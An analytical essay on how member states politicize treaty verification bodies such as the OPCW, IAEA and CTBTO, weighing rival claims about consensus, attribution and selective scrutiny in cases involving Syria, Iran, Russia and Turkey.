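# Politicization of treaty verification bodies by their member states

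## How treaty verification bodies work and where member states can press on them

A verification body is an international organization that checks whether states comply with a treaty. The OPCW does this for the ban on chemical weapons, the IAEA for the promise not to turn civilian nuclear material into bombs, and the CTBTO for the ban on nuclear test explosions. In each, a permanent staff called the secretariat inspects, analyses and reports. Policy-making organs (councils, boards and conferences of member states) then decide how to respond.

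The states under inspection therefore govern the inspecting body. They appoint its head, pay its costs, supply much of its evidence and vote on what its findings mean. A company also pays its own auditor, but it does not help judge whether it committed fraud. The arrangement exists because there is no authority above states to run the inspections, and few governments would admit inspectors over whom they had no say.

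To protect the staff, the founding texts of all three bodies forbid the secretariat to take instructions from outside the organization and forbid governments to try to influence it, in nearly the same words. Yet the Statute of the IAEA also makes the Director General "subject to the control of" the Board of Governors, its main committee of member states. Governments may therefore direct the staff collectively but not individually. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because collective decisions are made by adding up individual governments' votes.

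### The three organizations

The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. Under the convention's *Article VIII*, all parties sit in a Conference that adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once. The Conference also elects a 41-member Executive Council, which supervises the secretariat. The secretariat establishes facts and reports doubts it could not resolve, while the Council and the Conference judge compliance. Council seats are divided by region, and some in each region usually go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of members present and voting in the Conference, but two-thirds of all members in the Council, or 28 of 41, so an abstention in the Council has the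 same effect as a vote against. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page describes consensus as the Council's usual practice. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that wants a harder line on Russia, argues in *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021) that the two-thirds rule has let the OPCW work better than bodies where one member can block decisions. It says Russia has delayed decisions since 2017 without stopping the organization's work.

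The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, is best known for policing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though its own Statute dates from 1956. The treaty obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. All members sit in the General Conference, but the power lies with the 35-seat Board of Governors. The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's members, and the outgoing Board designates the rest as the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts seventy years of quarrels between governments over these seats. Twelve member states still belong to no regional group and so cannot sit on the Board. A simple majority of those present and voting settles most questions, though the budget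 needs two-thirds. At the minimum quorum of 24 members, 13 votes are always enough for a simple majority. On compliance, inspectors first determine whether a state has kept its undertakings, and the Board then makes its own finding.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, works under a treaty that has been open for signature since 1996 but is not in force. The treaty takes effect only once 44 listed states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not, although the total stood at 179 ratifications in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). For now, a Preparatory Commission of all 188 signatories runs the work and has a provisional secretariat led by an executive secretary. Its policy-making organs all aim for consensus, according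 to Mayhew and Höfter's *Navigating the CTBTO*. The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 321 stations: 170 seismic, 80 for airborne radioactivity, 60 for very low-frequency sound in the air and 11 for sound in the oceans. If the treaty enters into force, a 51-seat Executive Council will decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members.

The CTBTO's secretariat has the narrowest role of the three. The treaty's Protocol (CTBTO, 2023) has the organization's data centre locate events and screen out those that look natural or non-nuclear, but it leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to member states. Staff can report an event's time and location and how poorly its signal fits an earthquake, but governments decide whether to call it a nuclear explosion.

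### From a declaration to the Security Council

Suppose a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention secretly makes nerve agent in one building of a pesticide plant. Every party declares its relevant military and industrial sites, and inspectors visit those sites to check the declarations. If the state leaves the building out, inspectors won't routinely visit it, and such omissions can last a long time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, part of a chemical arsenal that the Assad government had never declared.

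Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection takes place only if another state requests it. Any party can request one anywhere on another party's territory, provided it hands over the information behind its concern. The Director-General gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

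By contrast, the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), in the Centre for International Law's text, allows an on-site inspection only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours. A government would therefore need only 22 members to abstain or be absent to protect a friendly state from a nuclear-test inspection, whereas blocking a chemical inspection takes a very large coalition.

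The inspectors take samples at the plant, and the OPCW sends them to designated laboratories, which are national laboratories it has certified. The laboratories keep that status by passing regular proficiency tests, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates published by the World Federation of United Nations Associations. If the results show sarin, for example, the secretariat can state that fact as a technical finding. The finding is not yet a judgment that a state broke the treaty, and it does not settle attribution, the question of who carried out a prohibited act. The answer may be obvious in a government's own factory, but it usually is not after an attack in a war zone.

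The inspectors' final report gives the facts and assesses how much access and cooperation the state granted. The Director-General sends it to every party, along with the accuser's and the accused's assessments. Under both the chemical treaty's Verification Annex and the test-ban treaty, the inspected state sees a draft before the report goes out and can propose changes. The test-ban treaty would give it 48 hours to comment and to identify information that it considers irrelevant and wants kept within the secretariat. The Director-General would have to adopt its proposed changes "wherever possible". Such clauses protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but they also let the inspected state influence what the report says. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations, which offers some protection against a report that plays down their disagreement.

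The OPCW Council, made up of member governments, then reviews the report and considers whether non-compliance has occurred. It also considers whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection, in which case that state may have to pay some of the cost. A non-compliance decision is a judgment by a policy-making organ that a state has broken its obligations. In the Council, 14 members can prevent one by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

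On paper, the IAEA's rules leave less room for choice. Inspectors "shall" report non-compliance to the Director General, who "shall" pass the report to the Board, which "shall" report it to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this sequence as automatic in theory. But the Board has discretion. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, it must make a formal finding before its duty to report begins, and nothing in the Statute obliges a governor to vote for one. By June 2022 the procedure had produced only six cases of safeguards non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre.

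In a referral, a policy-making organ reports a state's case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA Board must do this once it has found non-compliance. It referred Iran in September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The OPCW Council goes directly to the Security Council and the General Assembly in cases "of particular gravity and urgency". Under the test-ban treaty, the Conference, or the Council in urgent cases, "may" bring a matter to the United Nations, so referral is optional.

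Verification bodies mostly do not control the consequences of a violation. The IAEA can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials it supplied and suspend a member's privileges. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, in *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, observe that formal sanctions are practically limited to those in the Statute. The chemical and test-ban treaties do not allow members to expel a violator. Binding economic sanctions have to come from the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. If one of the five is the violator or protects it, verification may produce only a well-documented accusation. That is still useful, because other governments can learn from it what happened and each remains free to act alone.

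### What politicization means

Politicization means that member states shape a body's findings, agenda or leadership for reasons other than the evidence and the treaty. Those reasons are hard to identify from a vote, because a government shielding an ally and a government that honestly doubts the laboratory results can vote the same way, and the treaties entitle both to do so. One rough test is whether a government would have acted the same way, on the same evidence, if another state had been accused, but usually nobody can run that test cleanly. The term "politicization" is contested enough that *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, Findlay's study of the IAEA, puts it in quotation marks in a section heading.

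People also use "politicization" to mean at least four different things. The gravest is altering a technical finding, as when a government pressures staff to drop a result or to claim more certainty than the samples support. Such interference tends to leave evidence, such as earlier drafts, raw laboratory data and objections from staff, so outsiders may be able to check a specific accusation.

A verification body's choice of whom to investigate can be politicized even when every finding it publishes is accurate. A body might report truthfully on one country for twenty years and never closely examine its neighbour. Some of this selectivity is built into the design, because challenge inspections begin only when a government requests one, and governments request them more readily for adversaries than for friends. Proving improper selection requires finding two cases with similar evidence but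 different treatment, and such pairs are scarce because few cases are on record.

Governments can block the consequences of a finding later and more openly than they can interfere with the finding itself. The laboratory result stands, but they vote against acting on it or veto action in the UN Security Council. The votes are public, so the dispute is about why governments cast them.

Alleging bias to discredit a finding differs from the other forms of pressure because the charge of politicization is itself the political act, though it may also be true. After the September 2026 vote, Iran's mission in Vienna complained of a "political resolution" that the Board had "nonconsensually adopted", The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The Statute requires only a majority, so the lack of consensus does not show that anything improper happened. An allegation that identifies a contaminated sample or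 a deleted paragraph is more useful because others can check it.

It matters which of these a critic means, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. A vote that splits along alliance lines suggests that governments voted as allies, but it is very little evidence about whether the sample contained sarin.

### The points of pressure

Member states can press on a verification body at seven points, and the treaties themselves hand them most of the levers.

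- Appointment of the head: governments choose the director-general or executive secretary and can also get rid of one, as OPCW members did in 2002 at the urging of the United States.
- Mandate: governments decide which questions the staff may answer, and when the OPCW Conference voted in 2018 to let its secretariat identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria, Russia objected, as Orakhelashvili (2020) recounts, that the task exceeded the organization's powers and that 111 of 193 members had not supported it.
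- Money: members can pay late or withhold their dues, which costs them their vote only after two years' worth of arrears at the OPCW and the IAEA, and funding problems were already threatening test-ban monitoring in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).
- Access: the inspected state controls the gate, and Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, as the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported.
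- Evidence: governments own the OPCW's designated laboratories and the test-ban monitoring stations, and they decide how much to share from their national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other intelligence with which they watch one another.
- Votes: coalitions decide who sits on a council as well as what it concludes, and in 2023 OPCW members voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first time, according to FDD (2024).
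- Legal status: a handful of governments can keep a body provisional by declining to ratify its treaty, and until the test-ban treaty enters into force the CTBTO cannot carry out a single on-site inspection of a suspected test.

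## The view that powerful states use these bodies against rivals

Russia, China, Iran and, until it fell in December 2024, the Assad government in Syria have argued for years that the United States and its allies turn verification bodies against governments they want to weaken. Their diplomats usually mix the case with a good deal else, but underneath there is an argument with four steps:

1. A technical body has authority only while its members decide by consensus.
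2. Once members decide by majority vote, the body becomes an instrument of whoever has the majority.
3. That majority directs scrutiny at its adversaries and spares its allies.
4. The body's findings therefore lose their claim to neutrality.

### Consensus and the majority

Supporters of consensus argue that the inspected state controls access, and that a government that has just lost a vote has less reason to grant it. They also argue that if every member accepts a procedure in advance, including the states that may suffer from it, nobody can later dismiss the result as one side's work. The clearest official version of this argument is the position paper *Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), in which China complains that members "increasingly default to decision-making by voting" and that the convention's authority has eroded. At another OPCW session,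 Iran said consensus plays a "pivotal role" in the success of all disarmament treaties.

Some governments have retaliated after losing votes in verification bodies, which fits the claim that voting destroys a body's authority. After the 2018 vote on identifying the users of chemical weapons in Syria, the Syrian government refused to fund the resulting Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) or show it classified information, according to the Syrian ambassador's 2023 *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh*. When the IAEA Board censured Iran in November 2022, Tehran responded by enriching uranium to 60 percent at its site deep under a mountain at Fordow, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. After another vote in November 2025, it cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, the Arms Control Association reported. These events don't prove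 the claim, because the outvoted governments chose how to respond, and any government could produce the same evidence by retaliating.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention are supposed to seek consensus, but the treaty has always let them decide by a two-thirds majority when they can't reach it. If consensus were required, a state that had used nerve gas could veto the response.

Officials who say that majorities have captured the OPCW usually begin with the 2018 vote. Iran's *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Alireza Kazemi Abadi* (2022) objects that the decision passed "with only 82 votes in favour", and *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh* (2023) makes the same objection. This objection, like Russia's count of the members that did not support the decision, treats every state that abstained or stayed away as an opponent. Far fewer states have been firmly opposed. CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical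 Weapons* (2021) reports that 15 states, including China and Russia, voted against the Conference's suspension of some of Syria's rights in April 2021.

A newer complaint concerns seats on the OPCW's Executive Council. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win one, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, as the Ukrainian agency UNN reported in *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, responded that a single military and political bloc now held more than a third of the seats and would lead the Council, according to Telyashev (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*. But by his own count, the bloc has enough of the 41 seats to block decisions and far from enough to pass them, and a consensus rule would give every member that veto anyway.

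The concern that powerful states use these bodies against rivals fits the IAEA better, where a simple majority is usually enough for a decision. In November 2025 the Board passed a resolution against Iran by 19 votes to three, with 12 abstentions, according to the Iranian Foreign Ministry's *West insists on politicizing Iran’s nuclear issue* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced the September 2026 resolution that referred Iran to the Security Council. The 13 cosponsors they thanked in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) were mostly European states and US allies, along with several South American governments. Brazil, South Africa, India, Egypt and Thailand were among the eight abstainers, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026). The abstentions of some of the largest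 developing countries, which would neither condemn Iran nor defend it, don't clearly support either side.

### Who comes under scrutiny

The complaint about selectivity is the more persuasive part of the case, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consensus. Its standard example is Israel, which belongs to neither the chemical treaty nor the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi (2025), told the OPCW Conference in *Statement by H.E. Dr. Seyed Abbas Araghchi* that Israel "must be compelled to accede". Inspectors have no treaty powers over a state that never joined, so their absence from Israel is no sign of bias in the secretariat. The selectivity lies in which governments the powerful states force into the system, which a verification body doesn't control. Syria was also outside the chemical treaty until 2013, when it joined under threat of American military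 action, and nobody has put comparable pressure on Israel.

Araghchi's second example is weaker. He said that the United States "remains years behind" its schedule for destroying chemical weapons, but it finished in 2023, though 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Russia also finished late, in 2017, so members' patience was not limited to Western states. China has a similar complaint about the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned on its territory during the Second World War. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, Shen (2026) said that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them and asked for more OPCW monitoring of the work.

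The hardest example to rebut is the September 2026 resolution against Iran, which the United States helped write after bombing Iranian sites under IAEA safeguards. In their *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), China, Iran and Russia objected that the draft did not explicitly mention the attacks. Someone who thinks Iran broke its obligations can still find that omission hard to justify on technical grounds. The Board's treatment of South Korea, a US ally, also supports this view. In 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, and the Board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The comparison is imperfect because the scale was far smaller than Iran's and South Korea cooperated, but the Board did treat the two countries differently.

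Russia cites its current dealings with the OPCW as another example. It has sent the organization about 40 notes in three years alleging that Ukraine used toxic chemicals, and hopes that OPCW experts will visit Russia in 2027, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). Tarabrin, Russia's permanent representative to the OPCW, blamed the wait on forces inside the organization that want to preserve Ukraine's image as innocent. The number of notes does not show how good their evidence is, and a fair test of the charge would require a comparison with similar Ukrainian requests.

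### Fabricated findings, or partisan use of honest ones

Officials who say that a body's findings are no longer neutral can mean two things. The strong claim is that the secretariat fabricates findings at member states' request. The moderate claim is that inspectors report honestly, but member states act for partisan reasons when they choose the targets and the consequences.

The former Syrian government held the strong version of this view without reservation. Atieh told the Review Conference that Western states had designed the IIT "as a tool to fabricate accusations". Russia holds it too, at least about Syria. Russia's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents of the Alleged Use* (2020) describes the team's first report as biased and "completely predictable". It also raises some objections that others can check, such as the claim that bomb fragments were too corroded to date from 2017.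 After Assad fell, Russia's UN ambassador, Nebenzia, still said in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing* that the secretariat's record was "full of violations and falsifications". Independent support comes mainly from critics of the OPCW's report on the 2018 attack in Douma, including Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two former OPCW inspectors, all of whom Atieh cited. If they are right about Douma, that would be serious, but it would not show that the secretariat routinely invents findings.

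The best evidence against the strong version of this view would come from places that the accused government no longer controls. Syria has provided some. In 2023 Atieh insisted that his government had done everything the treaty required, and that Western states were using the OPCW's declaration team to accuse it of hiding weapons. Since Assad's fall, evidence of nerve agent has turned up at a previously undeclared site, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, and inspectors have seen undeclared bombs destroyed. The declaration team's suspicions were therefore well founded. These findings don't show who carried out any particular attack, and Syria's new rulers have reasons to discredit the old ones, but they count against the claim that the secretariat was inventing the problem.

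Nebenzia answered that so much territory had changed hands, and so many sites had been bombed, that nobody could trust new samples. He urged the secretariat to analyse the material it had gathered in earlier years instead. His worry about custody is reasonable, but the recommendation is odd because he had just called the secretariat's earlier record falsified. If neither the old evidence nor the new can be trusted, it is hard to see what could count against the strong version of this view.

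China is the main state that holds the moderate version of this view. In its statement on the IIT's first report, China (2020) objected to the team's mandate, its reliance on indirect evidence and its mostly Western staff, but did not call the report a forgery. Shen backed the OPCW's verification system and noted with some pride that China had received more than 540 industry inspections with no outstanding issues. The Chinese Foreign Ministry has supported the secretariat's search for leftover chemicals in Syria while opposing attribution. On Iran, China directs its criticism at the Board. In *H.E. Ambassador Li Song’s Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*, Li (2026) urged members to support the secretariat's dialogue with Tehran and pointed out that Israel and the United States attacked after the Board's resolution of June 2025. This sequence explains why a vote can look dangerous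 to the state it targets, though it doesn't show that the vote caused the attack.

Other governments share parts of this view. China Daily (2025) reported that diplomats from Brazil, Uganda, Qatar and Mongolia supported a Chinese appeal for consensus in November 2025, although Uganda's envoy admitted that reaching it had not been easy. Wanting more consensus does not mean that these governments believe the laboratories falsify results. Qatar, for example, was also helping the secretariat deal with Syria's new authorities.

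Iran moves between the two versions. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, accused the secretariat of "politically influenced reporting", then relied on its record, saying that it had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. These claims can be consistent, because a finding in Iran's favor is more credible if it comes from a body biased against Iran. But the lack of detected diversion is reassuring only to the extent that inspectors could check, and by then they had lost track of much of Iran's material.

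The moderate version is harder to refute because it concerns motives and comparisons. It would be weakened if a Western-led majority censured a close ally on evidence similar to that against an adversary, or if large non-aligned states regularly joined the majority. The votes on Iran are suggestive at best. USIP counted 26 in favour and five abstentions in November 2022, against 19 and 12 three years later. Support recovered to 23 in September 2026, with eight abstentions. Some of that movement may only reflect changes in the Board's membership, which occur every year. Still, a finding backed by 26 members is harder to dismiss as the work of one bloc than one backed by 19.

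### Whether its holders apply the rule to themselves

If a body's authority comes from consensus, those who defend consensus should want it even when it goes against their interests. Russia and China have a poor record on this. In February 2006 both voted to report Iran to the Security Council, over the opposition of Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. They could reply that the IAEA's rules allow majority decisions, but the same rules applied in September 2026.

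At the OPCW the evidence is more mixed. In 2017 Russia and Iran proposed that the Council instruct the Director-General to inspect the Syrian airbase at al-Shayrat, and by Russia's account the United States and its allies called the vote that defeated the proposal. On that account Russia did not force the vote, but it did ask the Council to direct the secretariat to a site Russia had chosen. After the 2023 Review Conference ended without agreement, Roper (2023), in *Statement to the 28th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, said for Britain that a small number of states had chosen to block it. Iran (2023) blamed the "political motivations" of those who had raised allegations about Iranian drones in Ukraine. Both accounts could be true, and under a consensus rule either side can prevent agreement by refusing.

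A government's view of how Executive Council members should be elected depends heavily on whether it expects to win. When the United States objected to Iran's election to the Council, Iran (2025) answered that membership was for regional groups to decide and that the Asian group had chosen it unanimously. The Eastern European group has no such agreement to back Russia, so Russia has stood in contested elections and complained about the results. Western governments are also selective about procedure. Britain supported majority votes when Assad was in power, but later urged the Council to pass its decision on destroying Syria's remaining weapons by consensus.

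Russia prefers to leave attribution to the UN Security Council. Tarabrin argued in TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization’s credibility* that the task belongs exclusively to the Council. The Council also decides by vote, but Russia and China can veto its decisions. This preference makes sense for a government that wants to protect itself and its allies, whereas caring about consensus for its own sake would give it no particular reason to choose the Council.

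Russia's own requests are also in tension with the strong version of its claim, that the inspectors are forgers. According to Sputnik, Moscow wants OPCW experts to come and examine its allegations against Ukraine. The invitation has some propaganda value even if nobody comes, but it would be strange for Russia to invite people it believed were forgers. The invitation makes more sense if Russia thinks the inspectors would report what they found, and that its difficulty is getting other members to allow the visit.

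## The view that charges of politicization protect violators

The United States, the European Union, Britain and France hold that most of the politics in a verification body comes from governments that have broken the treaty or are protecting one that has, and that complaints about politicization help these governments. The United States said in its *Statement on Agenda Item 9 (d)* at the OPCW Conference in November 2024, "Politicization is attacking the OPCW when it reveals facts we do not like."

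This definition is too convenient because it assumes the findings are correct, and it would cover an inspector who sincerely disputes a colleague's chemistry. A better argument for the view is that a body that can act only by consensus can be blocked by the accused government and its allies, and one that may describe an attack but never name the attacker can't deter the next one. So a government that wants the body to stay "technical", meaning that it acts by consensus and leaves culprits unnamed, is in effect asking it to keep quiet about violations.

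### Consensus as a veto

A consensus rule protects an accused state even if that state has no vote, because a single ally on the Council can block a decision. Members could in theory exclude the accused state from every decision about a violation, as they already do in votes on stopping a challenge inspection. Excluding Syria wouldn't have helped, because Russia could have objected instead.

The EU has a legal answer to the complaint that voting is illegitimate. Leinonen (2024), in *Statement of the European Union*, told the Conference that a state joining the convention accepts its rules, including majority voting and the effect of those votes on the budget. This legal point is correct, but a lawful vote can still be unwise.

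The convention's fifth Review Conference, in May 2023, shows some of the harm a veto can do. These conferences are held every five years and by custom adopt a final document by consensus. *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023) reports that Russia and Syria blocked the document because they objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons. This also prevented the adoption of everything else in the document. Albalawi and Burck (2023), of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, report that China and Japan had come close to agreed wording on the weapons Japan abandoned in China, so China, a leading defender of consensus, also lost out. The chair blamed a lack of time, and at five days it was the shortest review conference ever, but Albalawi and Burck doubt that a longer one would have changed the instructions delegates received from their governments.

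But members did not have to give Russia and Syria that veto, because they can vote at review conferences. CBW Events (2023), which published reports from the meeting, noted that some delegations had shown interest in voting, while others saw political drawbacks. Although Albalawi and Burck hold Russia responsible for the obstruction, they warn that regularly deciding without consensus could be self-defeating, because a norm depends on states sharing it. This warning is strongest for decisions about what the treaty means or what the organization should do next. It is weaker for judgments on one government's conduct, because a norm against poison gas can survive the objection of a government that has just broken it.

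Britain applies the same reasoning to seats on the Executive Council. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, from December 2025, argued that a state that breaches the convention must not decide how others implement it, and urged members to keep Russia off the council. They did so then and again a year later. But when Britain made this argument, the secretariat had confirmed CS, a tear gas, in samples from Ukraine without saying who used it, and Britain was itself still asking for that attribution. Its case against Russia therefore relied largely on its own conclusions and those of its allies. Members can vote against a candidate without a formal finding of a breach, but their vote does not establish that the candidate breached the convention.

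### Describing an attack without naming the attacker

The JIM's mandate lapsed in 2017, and members did not vote to let the OPCW name perpetrators in Syria until June 2018. In between, OPCW experts could establish where and when an attack happened "but not who was responsible", Britain's foreign secretary, Johnson (2018), complained in *Foreign Secretary's speech at the OPCW Special Conference of the States Parties*. After the vote, in *British diplomats have won the battle to name chemical weapons culprits*, Johnson mocked the earlier arrangement as a fiction in which chemical weapons fell from the sky by themselves. He compared the silence about the culprit to the mafia's vow of omerta.

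The argument about deterrence depends on what a commander expects to happen after an attack. If the worst outcome is a report that confirms sarin was used but does not name who used it, the commander's government can deny involvement, and other governments that would rather do nothing have an excuse. The argument assumes that preventing the use of chemical weapons requires identifying the users, as the American ambassador to the OPCW said in *Statement by H.E. Nicole Shampaine at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (Shampaine, 2025).

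The record gives only modest support to the claim that blaming violators deters them. By the end of 2016 the JIM had blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks, but this did not prevent the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun the following April, which the JIM later found a Syrian aircraft had carried out. The attacks at Saraqib and Douma came within five months of the JIM's end, as the deterrence claim would predict, but two attacks in a long war are very little evidence. Delay weakens the effect further. In January 2026 the IIT found that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service. The government responsible had fallen before the finding was issued.

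A narrower British argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether attribution deters anyone. The UK government told the Executive Council in October 2025 that attribution is essential to redressing breaches. After an attack, the Council can't ask the offending state to return to compliance, and the Conference can't suspend that state's rights, until somebody has established which state was responsible.

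Supporters of this view also need to separate the secretariat's findings from their own conclusions, and they sometimes don't. Shampaine (2026) told the Council in March that taking OPCW findings seriously "is not politicization". She then said that Russia was systematically using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. The three OPCW reports she cited had found riot control agents in samples from the front, but this doesn't establish that chloropicrin was used or who used the riot control agents. She may well be right about Russia, but a member could accept all three reports in full and still ask for more evidence.

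In the same speech, Shampaine herself expressed doubt about an accusation against Russia. Five European governments had announced that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's body contained a toxin found in South American dart frogs, and that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity to administer it. She called this deeply troubling "if true", and nobody would take that qualification for an attempt to protect Russia.

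### The Partnership against Impunity

France responded to the deadlock by taking some of the naming of perpetrators outside the OPCW. On 23 January 2018, two months after Russia vetoed the renewal of the JIM, it launched the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons. Members promise to collect and share evidence, support efforts to identify perpetrators, coordinate their positions and help other countries build the capacity to prosecute. They also publish the names of people and organizations they have sanctioned, with "the clear intention of naming and shaming", according to the French Embassy in the Netherlands' *Launch of the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical* (2018).

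Each name on the Partnership's website comes from sanctions that a member imposed under its own law. The Partnership does no investigating itself, so a listing reflects a government's judgment rather than an inspector's finding. The Partnership also accepts that naming is not enough. In *Supporting the OPCW upon the delivery of the fifth IIT report* (2026), which France (2026) asked the OPCW Council to publish as an official document, members wrote that the fight against impunity can progress only if states act to hold perpetrators to account. They noted that court proceedings were under way in several of their countries.

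The coalition extends beyond NATO and closely aligned states, and includes Ghana, Ivory Coast, Kuwait, Morocco, Peru, Senegal and Tunisia. But it had 40 states and the EU in April 2020, about two years after it began, and has the same number now, out of 193 parties to the convention. Brazil, India and South Africa are not members. Because the coalition invites every state to join and has stopped growing, it has probably already persuaded most of the states it is going to persuade.

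The group's launch also gave critics a reason to question the OPCW's impartiality. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) records that Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, spoke at the launch meeting in Paris. His appearance is no evidence that anyone altered a finding, but he headed an impartial secretariat and was speaking at the founding of a group set up by one side in a dispute among the OPCW's member states.

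### How governments obstruct investigators

Western governments and the analysts who agree with them point to a fairly consistent set of methods:

- Denied access: Syria kept the head of the IIT and his team out of the country, according to the Partnership's *Supporting the OPCW upon the delivery of the first IIT report* (2020).
- Missing records: Syria claimed not to know where the documents on its weapons program were, which the United States called implausible for an effort of that size.
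- Procedural delay: Russia and a small group of other states tried to hold up the IIT after failing to prevent its creation, according to Al-Bab's *Political pressures expected as new team starts investigating chemical attacks in Syria*.
- Votes against budgets: Russia votes against the OPCW's program and budget, which Albalawi and Burck read as a possible attempt to disrupt its operations.
- Exclusion of outside groups: a few states block the accreditation of NGOs, and 52 countries protested when these included the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization.
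- Publicity campaigns: Russia and Syria said that the Douma attack was staged with bodies brought from elsewhere and that the OPCW's report was doctored, according to The Moscow Times' *US Accuses Russia of Helping Syria Cover Up Chemical Weapons Attack* (2019).
- Spying and leaks: in April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to hack the OPCW's wifi from a neighboring car park, and Russia's foreign minister later read out parts of a confidential laboratory report, as Al-Bab recounts.

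The acts on this list are very different. Breaking into a network is indefensible whatever the OPCW has found. Voting against a budget is every member's right, and a government that sincerely thinks the IIT unlawful would refuse to pay for it. Syria had no right to shut inspectors out, because the convention and a Security Council resolution obliged it to cooperate with them. Its refusal is also some evidence of a violation, since an innocent government usually gains by letting inspectors in, although a government at war also has military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

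Guilty governments and their protectors are not the only ones who pressure investigators. When Edmond Mulet led the JIM, he said that his team constantly received messages "from many sides" telling it how to do its work, and that some senders warned they would reject the conclusions if the team did not comply.

American officials have treated complaints of politicization as evidence of guilt. In July 2025 the United States (2025) attributed such accusations to "those engaged in the development and use of chemical weapons". That is plausible for Assad's Syria but false as a general rule. In December 2023 the UAE Mission to the UN urged the Security Council to uphold the OPCW's technical nature and its consensus principle so that its work would not become political. The UAE was not disinterested, since it was rebuilding its ties with Assad, but nobody was accusing it of using chemical weapons.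 The American claim fits Brazil and Mongolia, which have also called for consensus, even less well.

### Cases against friends

The strongest objection to this view is that the same governments are much slower to press a case against one of their own partners. Turkey is a useful example because it belongs to both NATO and the Partnership.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Savary and van Aken wrote *Is Turkey violating the Chemical Weapons Convention?* (2022) for the Swiss and German branches of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. They reported that Turkey's defense minister, Hulusi Akar, had acknowledged in parliament that Turkish forces used tear gas in an operation against the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, in northern Iraq. They called this an outright violation and asked for an independent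 investigation.

When Russia does this in Ukraine, the European Union calls it a clear breach and asks for timely attribution. In the Turkish case, the Turkish news site Bianet reported, the OPCW pointed out that only a member state could trigger an investigation. The Turkish Embassy in London then cited the lack of an OPCW investigation as part of its denial. This is uncomfortably close to the situation Johnson had ridiculed over Syria, in which inspectors may not investigate on their own initiative and the accused government benefits from their silence.

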